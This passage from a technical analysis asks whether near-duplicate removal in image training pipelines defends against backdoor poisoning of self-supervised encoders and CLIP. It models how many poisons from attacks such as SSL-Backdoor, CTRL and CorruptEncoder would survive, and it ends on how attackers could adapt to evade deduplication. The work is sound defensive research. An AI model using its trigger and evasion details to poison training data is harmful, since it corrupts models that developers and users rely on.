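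On a full query set, this would mean about 3,830 correct matches and 430 false ones. Precision also depends on the size of the collection. Douze and colleagues point out that with ten times as many reference images and no extra copies, false matches would increase tenfold while correct ones stayed the same. False matches would then number about 4,300, and precision would fall from 90% to 47%.

A web collection is much larger than the benchmark and so contains more look-alikes, but it also contains far more real copies, most of them only lightly edited. When Aubin and colleagues checked MONET pairs by eye, the threshold of 0.75 worked well, and the pairs below it included different frames from one series.

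DINOv2's threshold of 0.6 accepts every pair that 0.75 does, plus those that score between the two. Some of these extra pairs will be heavily edited or partial copies, and others will be different photographs of similar things. There seems to be no published figure for SSCD's precision at 0.6, but it is presumably below 90% on DISC2021. A collector with more than a billion images can tolerate losing some good ones. The lower threshold helps remove poisons, because composites that share part of their content are more likely to reach 0.6 than 0.75.

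Aubin and colleagues plotted nearest-neighbour similarities for MONET. A large share fall below about 0.5, and a long tail of near-duplicates stretches towards 1.0. They describe the images as already deduplicated, but the tail suggests that they measured the similarities before the SSCD step.

If 100 million embeddings were spread at random over all directions in 512 dimensions, an image's nearest neighbour would typically have a similarity of about 0.25. A similarity of 0.5 therefore reflects some real resemblance, even between two different photographs. Poisons with similar subjects or settings start closer to the threshold than random pictures do, so they may need less shared content to cross it.

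### Scores when only part of an image matches

A simple geometric model helps to show what to expect from composites. Suppose that *a* and *b* are the embeddings of two unrelated pictures and point at right angles to each other, so that their similarity is 0. The embedding of a composite made from both lies somewhere between them:

$$z = \sqrt{w}\,a + \sqrt{1-w}\,b$$

The weight *w*, between 0 and 1, is how much of the composite's embedding comes from *a*. The composite's similarity to *a* is √*w*. Two composites that contain *a* with the same weight but have unrelated backgrounds have a similarity of only *w*. For an even mixture (*w* = 0.5), the similarity is 0.71 between each composite and *a*, and 0.50 between the two composites.

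| Match threshold | Weight needed to match the original | Weight needed for two composites to match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

In this model, two composites with the same object are harder to match than a composite and its source, though chaining could still put them in one duplicate group. With a weight of 0.4, two composites have a similarity of only 0.40, but each has a similarity of 0.63 with an image that shows little besides the shared object. If the pool contained such an image, a threshold of 0.6 would link both composites to it.

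Real embeddings will not follow the model exactly, and an object's weight in the embedding is not the same as its share of the picture's area. A sharply focused dog may account for most of an embedding while covering a third of the picture, especially if the background is a plain wall.

*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), a benchmark of methods for tracing images back to their originals, comes closest to measuring the effect of an edit's area. SSCD ranked the correct original first for 97.9% of the benchmark's 6,000 images with edits to part of the picture. However, the similarity between the edited image and its original stayed above the benchmark's threshold in 99% of cases when the edit covered 1% of the image, but in only 33% when it covered a quarter.

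The benchmark sets that threshold in its own way, so these percentages do not carry over directly to 0.6 or 0.75, but they show that two images can share three-quarters of their area and still fail a threshold test. In a deduplication pipeline, the neighbour search would probably find such a pair, but the threshold might reject it. Two poisons with the same object on different backgrounds often share much less than three-quarters of their area. Pizzi and colleagues also say that SSCD has difficulty detecting copied content in a small region of a composite, and that the task may need methods that compare images region by region.

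MONET provides some contrary evidence. Aubin and colleagues found pairs that still scored at least 0.75 after the background was replaced, though they do not report how much of the image the unchanged part covered. Two bar charts with the same design but completely different data scored 0.92, and two quotation images with the same portrait but different words scored 0.91. If an attacker made poisons from a fixed layout and varied only the small details, deduplication would probably remove nearly all of them.

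Reused cut-outs fall between these cases. The object is identical, but its size and position can change and the background is new each time. There appears to be no published measurement of SSCD's similarity for two such composites, so any estimate of how many would match has to start from how much of each image the object fills.

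## A shared trigger pasted on different photographs

In the attack by Saha and colleagues, which later papers call SSL-Backdoor, each poison is a different photograph of the target class with a small coloured square pasted on it. Two poisons share only the square, which is probably too small to make them match. But a poison will probably match a clean copy of its original photograph if the pool contains one.

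### The poisons and their success rates

Saha and colleagues used ten triggers from earlier research. Each is a four by four grid of randomly coloured pixels, enlarged and smoothed. For each experiment they chose one trigger and one class from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They pasted the trigger, at 50 by 50 pixels and in a random position, onto half of the photographs in that class, which made about 650 poisons. Each poison replaced its original, so the encoder never trained on both.

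Saha and colleagues report how many triggered test images the classifier mistook for the target class. Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, reused their poison code and turned these counts into success rates. The test set has 50 images in each of the 99 other classes, so the classifier can make at most 4,950 such mistakes:

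$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{images mistaken for the target class}}{4950} \times 100\%$$

The table applies this formula to the averages over ten pairs of class and trigger.

| Training method | Mistakes with a clean encoder | Mistakes with a backdoored encoder | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 23 | 461 | 9.3% |
| MSF | 13 | 830 | 16.8% |
| BYOL | 15 | 1,442 | 29.1% |
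| MAE | 13 | 82 | 1.7% |

MoCo v2, MSF and BYOL all match crops of the same image, while MAE reconstructs hidden patches. Tejankar and colleagues repeated the attack and got higher rates for MoCo v2 (14.2%) and BYOL (42.0%). These rates are averages, and individual classes differ widely. In the original BYOL experiments, the rate was 6% for vacuum cleaners and 74% for gas masks. The number of poisons that must survive deduplication for the backdoor to work therefore probably varies a lot too.

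Tejankar and colleagues also attacked a vision transformer, the type of network that DINOv2 uses. They trained it with MoCo v3, another crop-matching method, and the attack succeeded 34.5% of the time at a poison rate of 0.5% and 51.2% at 1%.

MAE's low rate is harder to interpret because Saha and colleagues fine-tuned the whole MAE network on labelled images instead of training only a linear classifier. When Tejankar and colleagues did the same to their backdoored transformer, its rate fell from 34.5% to 13.9%. That is still well above MAE's rate, so hidden-patch training probably also gives some protection.

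Attacks have improved since then. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) reports gains in success rate of 1.2% to 45.9% over earlier attacks on ImageNet-100, though its poisons also contain a reference image.

### How much of the picture two poisons share

A 50 by 50 pixel trigger covers 5.0% of a 224 by 224 image, the size at which many encoders train, but only 1.3% of a 500 by 375 image, a common size for ImageNet photographs. Saha and colleagues do not say whether they pasted the trigger before or after resizing.

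Tejankar and colleagues say the trigger covers about 5% of the image, which fits an image of 224 by 224 pixels. They also searched the poisoned training set for patches that behave like a trigger, and the search worked best with patches about 50 pixels wide. A trigger pasted onto a 500 by 375 photograph would have shrunk to about 34 pixels in a typical resizing step. Both clues favour the 5% figure, but neither is conclusive.

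The attack's success depends on where the trigger is placed. Li, Pang and colleagues, in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, repeated the attack on 64 by 64 images with the trigger always in the lower right corner. The success rate fell to between 1.1% and 1.3%, about the same as guessing, compared with 5.5% to 10.2% for random positions. They suggest that random crops often damage the trigger or cut it off. Tejankar and colleagues left a margin of a quarter of the image's width or height between the trigger and the edges.

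Covering more of each poison with the shared trigger helps the attacker only a little. When Tejankar and colleagues pasted five triggers on each poison, covering about 25% of the image, the success rate on the vision transformer rose from 34.5% to 40.3%. They also tested larger triggers, with Rottweilers as the target class and BYOL as the training method. The standard 50-pixel trigger succeeded 39% of the time, a 75-pixel trigger 32%, and a 100-pixel trigger about 50%. An attacker therefore has little reason to use a trigger that covers much more than 5% of the image.

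### Whether the trigger can link two poisons

SSCD's architecture does not rule out a match based on a small patch. Its pooling step gives extra weight to strong features, so a feature that appears only in the trigger keeps about 37% of its peak strength when the trigger covers 5% of the grid, and 24% when it covers 1.3%. If SSCD ignores the trigger, its training must be the cause.

That training probably does teach SSCD to ignore the trigger, as it does emoji and text. It also gives the model almost no practice at matching images that share only a tiny area. Pizzi and colleagues set the mixing proportions to avoid pictures that come almost entirely from one source, so one source contributes 5% or less in only about 1.5% of mixtures, which is roughly one in 1,400 of all training images.

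Unlike an emoji, the trigger is the same in every poison. But the collector uses a pretrained copy of SSCD and does not train it on the pool, so this repetition does not affect SSCD.

The geometric model of composites gives a rough idea of how much difference the trigger could make. Let *w* be the trigger's weight in each poison's embedding and *s* the similarity of the two base photographs. If the trigger's own embedding is unrelated to both photographs, the two poisons have a similarity of

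$$w + (1-w)\,s$$

| Similarity of the base photographs | Trigger weight needed to reach 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.55 | 0.11 |

If the trigger's weight equals its 5% share of the area, it links two photographs only if their similarity is already at least 0.58. The trigger is a sharp, brightly coloured square, so its weight could be larger than its area suggests. But its weight would have to be nearly a half to link two photographs with a similarity of 0.25.

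Chaining could still cause trouble for the attacker, because 650 poisons form 210,925 pairs. Each link joins at most two groups, so it removes at most one more poison. Cutting 650 poisons to 65 would therefore take at least 585 links, or about one pair in 360. That is unlikely for unrelated photographs, since many MONET images scored below about 0.5 even with their nearest neighbour, and two randomly chosen images would usually score much lower.

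Attackers can avoid look-alike base photographs by choosing more varied pictures, which can come from more than one class. Using the full ImageNet training set, Saha and colleagues spread their poisons across ten kinds of cat, from Persian cats to jaguars, at a total poison rate of 0.1%. Five of the ten classes that the classifier most often assigned to triggered images were cats.

### When the clean original is also in the pool

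The trigger leaves about 95% of the base photograph unchanged. It doesn't crop the photograph severely or place it on an unrelated background, the edits that Papakipos and colleagues found hardest to detect. In the geometric model, the similarity between a poison and its clean original is √(1 − *w*), or 0.97 for a trigger weight of 0.05. The similarity falls below DINOv2's threshold of 0.6 only if the weight exceeds 0.64, and below MONET's threshold of 0.75 only if the weight exceeds 0.44.

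In the benchmark from *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, matches became less reliable as the edited area grew. A trigger covering 5% of the image is much closer in size to the benchmark's smallest edits than to its largest, so most poisons should match their originals, but perhaps not all.

Suppose that a duplicate group contains one poison and *m* clean copies of its base photograph, and that the pipeline keeps one image at random. Each of the *m* + 1 images is equally likely to stay, so

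$$P(\text{poison survives}) = \frac{1}{1+m}$$

The poison is certain to survive if the pool contains no clean copy, and has a 50% chance of surviving if it contains one. The expected number of survivors in a batch is the sum of the poisons' survival probabilities. The table gives this sum for an invented batch of 650 poisons.

| Number of poisons | Clean copies of each base photograph | Chance of survival | Expected survivors |
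|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1 | 300 |
| 200 | 1 | 1/2 | 100 |
| 100 | 4 | 1/5 | 20 |
| 50 | 9 | 1/10 | 5 |
| **650** | | | **425** |

In this example, deduplication removes about 35% of the poisons. If the whole pool shrinks by 15%, as DINOv2's did, the poison rate falls to 77% of its original value. But deduplication removes a larger share of the clean copies, leaving only 225 of 1,050. Where a poison survives, no clean version of its photograph remains.

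Every base photograph would need nine clean copies in the pool to reduce the batch to about 65 poisons, too few for the original attack to work. This is probably unrealistic for ordinary pictures, judging by DINOv2's figures. Self-deduplication removed about 200 million of 1.3 billion images. Every group of two or more near-duplicates loses at least half its images, so such groups held at most about 400 million images, or 31% of the pool.

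Suppose an attacker picks 650 base photographs at random from the pool and adds one poison for each. At least 69% of these photographs have no other copy in the pool, so deduplication keeps either the poison or the original, each half the time. The expected number of surviving poisons is therefore between about 225 and 325. The attack would be weaker but might still work. An attacker who used the top results of an image search would probably lose more poisons, because popular pictures have more copies.

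These estimates count only the clean copies left after the earlier hash pass. A photograph reposted a thousand times without changes may enter the SSCD step as a single image. But if the hash is also insensitive to the trigger, the hash pass chooses which image to keep from a group containing the poison and all thousand copies.

The rule for choosing which image to keep also matters. MONET's pipeline keeps the version with the best resolution, so it would always keep a 500 by 375 original over a poison saved at 224 by 224 pixels. GPIC's rule is more lenient. It removes one image from a group of two only if their similarity is above 0.9625, so a trigger with a weight above about 0.07 could leave both the poison and its original in the collection.

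An attacker can also create matches by using the same base photograph more than once. If *a* poisons and *m* clean copies form one group, at most one poison can remain, and the chance that one does is *a*/(*a* + *m*).

### Poisons made from benchmark photographs

Saha and colleagues took their base photographs from ImageNet's training set, which DINOv2's relative deduplication may have covered. If it did, it would probably delete nearly all of their poisons, since each would match its own original and this step removes every pool image in a group that contains such a match. At the lower threshold of 0.45, the trigger would need a weight of about 0.80 to prevent the match. If the deduplication did not cover the training set, most of the poisons would avoid a direct match.

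Running the original SSL-Backdoor poisons through DINOv2's pipeline would be a poor test of deduplication as a defence. The pipeline might remove almost all of them, but mostly because of where the base photographs came from, so the result would not show that deduplication works well against triggers. A fair test would use photographs that appear in neither the benchmarks nor the web pool.

An attacker can use photographs from outside the developer's dataset. Tejankar and colleagues added 700 poisoned pictures of one dish from Food101, a collection of food photographs, to an otherwise clean ImageNet-100 training set. Averaged over four dishes, the classifier mistook 3,127 of 5,000 triggered pictures of other food for the target dish, or about 63%. Food101 is also one of DINOv2's benchmarks, so relative deduplication might catch these particular poisons too.

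With unpublished photographs, *m* is zero. If the pictures are varied enough, self-deduplication should remove almost none of the poisons, and relative deduplication could remove them only through chains of weaker matches. Relative deduplication deleted about 32% of the remaining pool. If it removed poisons at the same rate, 650 would fall to about 440, but the poison rate would stay the same because clean images would be removed in the same proportion. It might remove a larger share of poisons that show common benchmark subjects, such as dogs.

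The trigger also has slightly more influence at the lower threshold. With a weight of 0.05, it can link poisons whose base photographs have a similarity of 0.42 to 0.45, and probably many more pairs fall in that range than just below 0.6. These extra links would matter only if a poison in the chain also connected to a benchmark image.

Taking 650 suitable photographs is more work than downloading them. Photographing one dog in one garden would save effort, but many of the pictures might look like frames from a burst and match one another.

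### A faint trigger across the whole image

Li and colleagues designed CTRL, an attack whose trigger covers the entire image. They separate the picture's brightness from its colour and divide the two colour channels into blocks. In each block they strengthen two fine repeating patterns, then convert the result back into an ordinary picture. If the blocks are 32 pixels wide, each pattern at the default strength of 50 shifts a pixel's colour value by at most about 3 levels out of 255. Li and colleagues describe the change as invisible to people.

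Because the pattern repeats everywhere, random crops cannot remove it. Li and colleagues explain the attack with a simplified model in which the embedding of a poison is a mixture of the photograph *x* and the trigger *r*:

$$f(x_*) = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\,f(r)$$

Training makes two crops of a poison more similar. In this model, with a plus sign marking the second crop, their similarity is

$$(1-\alpha)^2 f(x)^\top f(x^+) + \alpha^2 f(r)^\top f(r^+) + \alpha(1-\alpha)\left[f(x)^\top f(r^+) + f(r)^\top f(x^+)\right]$$

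The first term compares the photograph with itself, and the second compares the trigger with itself. The last term grows when the photograph and the trigger have similar embeddings, so training moves the trigger's embedding towards the target class.

With 1% of the training images poisoned, CTRL succeeded 20% to 39% of the time on ImageNet-100, depending on the training method. On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images in 100 classes, it succeeded 42% to 84% of the time. The ImageNet-100 images were only 64 by 64 pixels, so the attack may work differently on full-size photographs.

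CTRL's trigger fills the whole image, but two CTRL poisons should still be only about as similar to SSCD as their base photographs are. SSCD is trained to match images before and after edits, and several of these edits weaken or erase the trigger. Conversion to grey removes the colour channels, strong blur smooths out fine detail, and JPEG compression often discards fine colour variation. SSCD should therefore learn to ignore the trigger.

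For the same reason, a CTRL poison should match its clean original even more closely than a poison with a coloured square does. The hash pass, which takes less compute, might also catch it, because the pHash method used for MONET works on a small grey version of the picture and CTRL leaves brightness almost unchanged. The poison and its original should therefore get nearly the same hash. In that case *m* includes even the identical reposts that a hash pass would otherwise have merged before the SSCD step.

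A stronger trigger might stop the poison from matching its original, but it could also ruin the attack. When Li and colleagues increased the trigger's strength, the success rate rose to about 100% and then fell to zero because the trigger dominated the embedding and no longer resembled the target class.

Losing some poisons seems to hurt CTRL less than SSL-Backdoor. On CIFAR-100, with the contrastive method of Chen and colleagues, Li and colleagues measured these success rates:

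| Poison rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 69% |
| 0.7% | 64% |
| 0.5% | 59% |
| 0.3% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 12% |

Removing half of the poisons from the 1% attack would lower its success rate only from 69% to about 59%. Removing nine in ten would still leave it at 12%, compared with about 1% for guessing. An attacker can also make up for lost poisons by using a stronger trigger on the images shown to the finished system, which never go through deduplication. On CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes, raising the strength of only this later trigger from 50 to 250 increased the success rate from 36% to 99%.

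All of this assumes that SSCD gives a triggered image and its original a high similarity score, but there appears to be no published measurement of that score. Papers on hidden triggers usually measure how visible the change is. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self supervised Learning* (2025) limits how far the trigger can move an image from its original, in both pixels and network features, and reports image quality using SSIM (structure), PSNR (pixel error) and LPIPS (network features). Good results on these measures make a match with the original more likely, but they cannot be converted into an SSCD score. Measuring that score directly would take little work because both SSCD and the code for SSL-Backdoor are public.

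## A few reference objects reused across many poisons

Poisons in CorruptEncoder, the attack by Zhang and colleagues, share much more than a small trigger. Each of the 650 poisons contains one of three cut-out objects from the target class, and the object takes up nearly half of the picture. Deduplication would leave three poisons if a copy detector matched every pair with the same object, and all 650 if it matched none. The result depends on how strongly the object affects the embedding and on how matches chain together.

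### How CorruptEncoder works

The attacker needs only three photographs of the target class. Zhang and colleagues traced the main object in each by hand and discarded its background. For every poison, their software combines one of the three objects with a random scene photograph from the Places365 collection, using one of four layouts. The object goes on the left, right, top or bottom, and a 40-by-40-pixel trigger goes near the middle of the remaining space.

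They compared the attack with SSL-Backdoor, the shared-trigger attack by Saha and colleagues, on four classification tasks. The poison rate was 0.5% for both.

| Task | CorruptEncoder | SSL-Backdoor | Clean encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, the 100 classes used to train the encoder | 96.2% | 5.5% | 0.4% |
| ImageNet, 100 other classes | 89.9% | 14.3% | 0.4% |
| Pet breeds | 72.1% | 4.6% | 1.5% |
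| Flower species | 89.0% | 1.0% | 0% |

Later results make the gap look less certain. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* compares the two attacks again, using an improved version of CorruptEncoder and the original reference images. With MoCo v2, the training method in the table above, CorruptEncoder succeeded 55.1% of the time and SSL-Backdoor 50.9%. With BYOL, the rates were 20.4% for CorruptEncoder and 70.2% for SSL-Backdoor. Longer training may explain part of the difference from Zhang and colleagues' results. They used 200 passes through the data, while the new comparison used 300, and CorruptEncoder's success rate often reached 60% to 80% within the first 100 passes and then declined.

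So reusing objects may not make an attack stronger. The clearest advantage of reuse is that the attacker has to find three pictures of the target class instead of 650.

### Why the object fills about half the image

Zhang and colleagues calculated how often two random crops separate the object from the trigger, averaging over all crop sizes *s* up to the largest possible, *S*:

$$p = \frac{1}{S}\int_0^S p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds$$

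Here *p₁* is the chance that a crop falls entirely inside the object, and *p₂* is the chance that a crop contains the whole trigger and none of the object.

A background only slightly wider than the object leaves little room for a crop that contains the trigger and misses the object, but if the background is very wide, few crops fall entirely inside the object. The best width is about twice the object's. The best height is the same as the object's, because extra space above or below makes both kinds of crop less likely.

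For a square object five times as wide as the trigger, the formula gives a 0.3% chance of a useful pair of crops when the background is 1.5 times as wide as the object, 2.2% when it is twice as wide and 1.2% when it is three times as wide. In the experiments, the attack success rate also peaked when the background was twice as wide as the object.

The attacker therefore can't shrink the object to avoid a copy detector without weakening the attack. The object's bounding box fills half of the poison image, but the cut-out covers somewhat less because the background shows around its outline.

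### How much other attacks reuse

Liu, Jia and Gong (2022), in *PoisonedEncoder*, made each poison by joining two whole pictures side by side or one above the other. Their main attack has no trigger and makes a classifier mislabel one particular picture, which the attacker joins to pictures of the target class. They used 50 target-class pictures and four layouts, so only 200 different poisons were possible, but they added 500 or 1,000 poisons to the training set.

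Many of these poisons were therefore exact copies of one another. If the software picks the picture and layout at random each time, 500 draws give about 184 different poisons and 1,000 draws give about 199. Comparing files would remove the duplicates. Liu and colleagues point out that a developer can do this, but that it is not enough when the attacker has many target-class pictures.

Varying the layout also made their attack stronger. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, the attack succeeded in 40% to 60% of trials with a single layout and in 80% with all four combined. Each setting had only ten trials, so these figures are rough.

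In the backdoor version, Liu and colleagues joined each of the 50 target-class pictures to ordinary pictures, drawn from a set of 500, that carried a trigger. The attack succeeded 96.5% of the time on tiny images. PoisonedEncoder succeeded 44% to 77% of the time when Zhang and colleagues used larger images and limited it to the same three reference pictures as CorruptEncoder.

Noisy Alignment, the 2025 attack, also joins a target-class picture to a triggered picture, but it draws both at random from sets as large as the batch of poisons. A picture therefore appears about once on average, though some appear several times and others never. About 411 of the 650 target-class pictures would appear at least once.

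| Attack | Poisons | Target-class pictures available | Average uses of each | Survivors if every pair sharing one matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorruptEncoder | 650 | 3 | 217 | 3 |
| PoisonedEncoder, backdoor version | 500 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Noisy Alignment | 650 | 650 | 1 | About 411 |

If a shared triggered picture also caused a match, chains of matches would join nearly all of the PoisonedEncoder poisons into one group. About 170 Noisy Alignment poisons would still remain, because many poisons in that attack share neither half with any other.

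### When two poisons with the same object match

The formula for two poisons that share a trigger, *w* + (1 − *w*)*s*, also applies to two poisons that share an object. Here *w* is the object's weight and *s* is the similarity of the two backgrounds. The table shows how similar the backgrounds must be for the poisons to match.

| Object's weight | DINOv2 (threshold 0.6) | MONET (0.75) | GPIC (0.90) |
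|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | Any | 0.17 | 0.67 |

Two poisons that share an object with a weight of one half come close to DINOv2's threshold but fall well short of GPIC's. The four layouts probably make little difference, because SSCD's pooling step discards most information about position. Even if each combination of object and layout formed its own group, the three objects would produce only 12 groups.

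Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) report the closest measurements in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, a study of whether image generators copy parts of their training pictures. They made composites from known sources and tested how well ten networks could find the source. They scored each network by mean average precision, which is 100 when every correct match ranks above every wrong one.

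| What the composite shares with its source | SSCD's score |
|---|---|
| An object or background, edited and pasted into another picture | 66 to 67 |
| A square patch of random size, pasted into another picture | 89.8 |
| A square patch covering 20%, with the rest filled in by an image generator | 96.1 |
| Half the picture, with the rest filled in by an image generator | 99.9 |

The first row is the most relevant to CorruptEncoder. It may underestimate how well SSCD would recognise the attack's objects, because Somepalli and colleagues flipped, blurred and recoloured the pasted regions, and resized the objects. The last two rows probably overestimate it, because an image generator tends to continue the scene, while CorruptEncoder's backgrounds are unrelated to the object.

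These scores show that an SSCD embedding retains a good deal of information about a pasted object. But they measure rankings, and a source can rank first with a similarity of 0.4 if everything else scores 0.2. They also come from matching a composite to its source, which is easier in the geometric model than matching two composites with unrelated backgrounds.

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, measured an average similarity of 0.78 between images that shared a trigger, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary pairs. However, they used embeddings from the backdoored network itself, which had learned from the poisons to give triggered images similar embeddings. SSCD has had no such training, so this figure can't be used to estimate its similarity scores.

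Liu and colleagues came closest to testing deduplication on poisons that share a picture. After removing exact duplicates, they sorted the training images into 100 clusters by pixel values and discarded the four tightest clusters, one for each layout. This stopped the attack when the poisons contained whole pictures, but it missed nearly all of the poisons when the attacker first took a random crop of each picture. Pixel comparison is far more sensitive to cropping than SSCD, so SSCD might have caught many of those poisons.

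### How a few matches can remove most of the poisons

Because DINOv2's pipeline chains matches, it can remove most of a batch even when few pairs match. To model this as a random graph, suppose that 217 poisons share one object and that each pair matches independently with probability *p*. Each poison then has an average of *c* = 216*p* matches.

If *c* is below 1, chains soon end and the groups stay small. Once *c* passes 1, which happens when about 0.5% of pairs match, one large group starts to form. A poison stays out of it only if none of its matches are in it, so the share *S* of poisons in the large group satisfies

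$$S = 1 - e^{-cS}$$

At *p* = 1.4%, *c* is about 3 and *S* is about 94%. For each object, deduplication leaves one poison from the large group and 11 or 12 that were in small groups or had no match. About 37 poisons remain across the three objects.

The next table compares this with a pipeline that goes through the images in order and removes an image only if it directly matches one already kept.

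| Share of same-object pairs that match | Survivors with chaining | Survivors without chaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 580 | 590 |
| 0.25% | 475 | 520 |
| 0.5% | 300 | 440 |
| 1% | 90 | 350 |
| 1.4% | 37 | 300 |
| 2% | 12 | 250 |

With chaining, the number of survivors can change abruptly. Suppose all poisons have the same object weight and their backgrounds' embeddings point in random directions. At DINOv2's threshold, raising the weight from 0.54 to 0.56 would increase the share of matching pairs from about 0.16% to 2% and reduce the number of survivors from about 540 to 12. Real scenes resemble one another to varying degrees, so the change would be more gradual, but a small error in the estimated weight could still make a large difference.

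The model also implies that adding more poisons with the same object can reduce the number that survive. For a given *p*, the number of survivors per object peaks at about 1/(2*p*), when the attacker uploads about 1/*p* poisons with that object. At *p* = 1.4%, 71 poisons would leave about 36 survivors, but 217 would leave only 12 or 13.

Real matches are not independent, so these numbers are only a guide. Some poisons will match many others because their backgrounds are plain. A dog pasted onto clear sky might have a weight of 0.8. If two poisons share the same dog but have unrelated backgrounds, their similarity is √(*w₁w₂*), where *w₁* and *w₂* are their weights. The dog on clear sky would therefore match every such poison with a weight of at least 0.45. One poison like this could join most of the batch into a single group, even if few other pairs matched.

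The original reference photograph could have the same effect if it is in the pool. If the dog has a weight of 0.8 in that photograph and 0.5 in each poison, the photograph's similarity to each poison is 0.63, just above DINOv2's threshold. All 217 poisons would then be in one group with the photograph, and the pipeline might keep only the photograph.

Dependence between matches can also help the attacker. If all the matches are among poisons with snowy backgrounds, for example, deduplication removes poisons only from that group. It would remove more if the same number of matches were spread evenly across the batch.

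A poison can also match the clean original of its background. With an object weight of one half, the similarity between them is 0.71, higher than the 0.50 between two poisons. Places365 pictures came from the web, so some originals may be in the pool. Each match puts one poison at risk of removal but doesn't connect poisons with different backgrounds.

The improved version, CorruptEncoder+, may be easier to deduplicate. Zhang and colleagues replaced 130 of the 650 poisons with images that each join one of the three reference photographs to one of five further photographs of the target class. This raised the success rate for pet breeds from 72.1% to 93.6%. Only 15 such pairs are possible, and Zhang and colleagues say the 130 images include duplicates. These images could also link the groups for different objects, because the same further photograph can appear beside different reference photographs.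 If every shared picture or object caused a match, all 650 poisons would form one group.

### Whether the survivors are enough

If three poisons survive in a training set of 130,000 images, the poison rate falls from 0.5% to about 0.002%. With 37 survivors it is about 0.03%, and with 300 about 0.23%. These figures leave out the small increase from removing clean duplicates.

Zhang and colleagues found that CorruptEncoder's success rate rises quickly with the poison rate and then levels off. The success rate may therefore fall only slightly when deduplication removes the first few hundred poisons, and much more when it removes the last hundred. Noisy Alignment, which also relies on crops, succeeds more than half the time at a poison rate of 0.2%, or about 260 images. SSL-Backdoor had almost no effect with about 65 images. If CorruptEncoder behaves similarly, the backdoor would probably still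 work if 300 poisons remained after deduplication, but probably not if only 37 did.

On this estimate, a pipeline with chaining defeats the attack if somewhat more than 1% of same-object pairs match, but without chaining the attack would still work even at 2%. Noisy Alignment would probably survive either pipeline if only shared target-class pictures caused matches, because its 411 surviving poisons would make up about 0.3% of the training set.

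The number of poisons may matter more than their rate. Carlini and Terzis put a backdoor into CLIP, a system that learns from pictures and their captions, and varied the size of the training set. With 300 poisons, the attack worked about equally well on sets of 50,000 to 3 million examples, but with 75 it weakened on sets larger than a million. A few hundred surviving poisons might therefore be dangerous in a much larger collection than ImageNet-100, although putting a backdoor into a model trained on images alone usually takes far more poisons than it does with CLIP.

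### Objects cut from benchmark photographs

Zhang and colleagues took their reference objects from the test images of the task they were attacking. DINOv2's relative deduplication might therefore remove all of these poisons instead of keeping one per object.

Its lower threshold of 0.45 makes this more likely. If the object has a weight of 0.7 in the original test photograph, a poison matches that photograph when the object's weight in the poison is at least 0.29. Two poisons with unrelated backgrounds match each other when the object has a weight of at least 0.45 in both. If the object fills nearly half of each poison, the poisons probably match the photograph and may match each other.

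An attacker can easily avoid this by photographing three new objects or finding pictures outside the benchmarks. The published poisons would therefore be as poor a test of deduplication as SSL-Backdoor's. New photographs also remove the risk that the pool already contains a copy of the reference picture, but the poisons still share the same objects.

### One picture with many captions

Image-text training allows an attack that repeats an entire picture. CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. To make CLIP mistake one specific photograph for a basketball, Carlini and Terzis added that photograph to the training set several times, each time with a different caption about basketball. They varied the captions because the text encoder could otherwise adapt to one odd caption, leaving the image encoder unchanged.

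With three such pairs among 3 million, the attack succeeded 40% of the time. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) reached a 100% success rate by poisoning 0.01% of their collection, or roughly 230 pairs.

A pipeline that removes duplicate images would keep one of these pairs, regardless of their captions. A pipeline that compares whole image-caption pairs might keep them all. Carlini and Terzis note that a little random noise can get past an exact comparison of images. It should not get past SSCD, since the noisy copies would still look almost identical. One remaining pair might still have some effect, given that three succeeded so often, but the attacker could no longer increase the success rate by adding captions.

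*Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) reports a test of duplicate removal in a related setting, an attack on a system that looks up pictures and text in a database before it answers a question. In one version of the attack, all the poisons for a given question used the same picture. Removing exact copies left one poison per question and made the attack much less effective. Another version used a different generated picture for each poison, and removing duplicates had no effect on it.

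Repeated pictures can also create a backdoor by accident. In Conceptual Captions, a collection of about 3 million captioned web pictures, Huang and colleagues found 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake with number-shaped candles, all with the same caption. They recovered a pattern from a CLIP model trained on the collection. When they added this pattern to test images, the model classified 92% of them as the cake. A similar pattern worked 99% of the time on a public model trained on a larger collection.

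The cake pictures were similar rather than identical, so comparing files would not have removed them all. SSCD might have grouped most of them, since pictures made from one template scored above 0.9 in MONET. Huang and colleagues do not report how similar the cake pictures were, but the pictures would make a good test case for deduplication because they come from a real collection and are known to have affected trained models.

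## Attackers who take deduplication into account

Deduplication might reduce 650 poisons that share three objects to a few dozen images, or even to three. An attacker who expects this can make the poisons more varied or try to cause errors in the copy detector. Researchers have measured parts of both approaches, mostly for other purposes, but no published study appears to have tested either against a pipeline like DINOv2's.

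### The cost of variety

CorruptEncoder probably needs a few hundred surviving poisons to work. If deduplication leaves one poison per object, the attacker would need a few hundred objects instead of three and would lose the main advantage of reusing objects.

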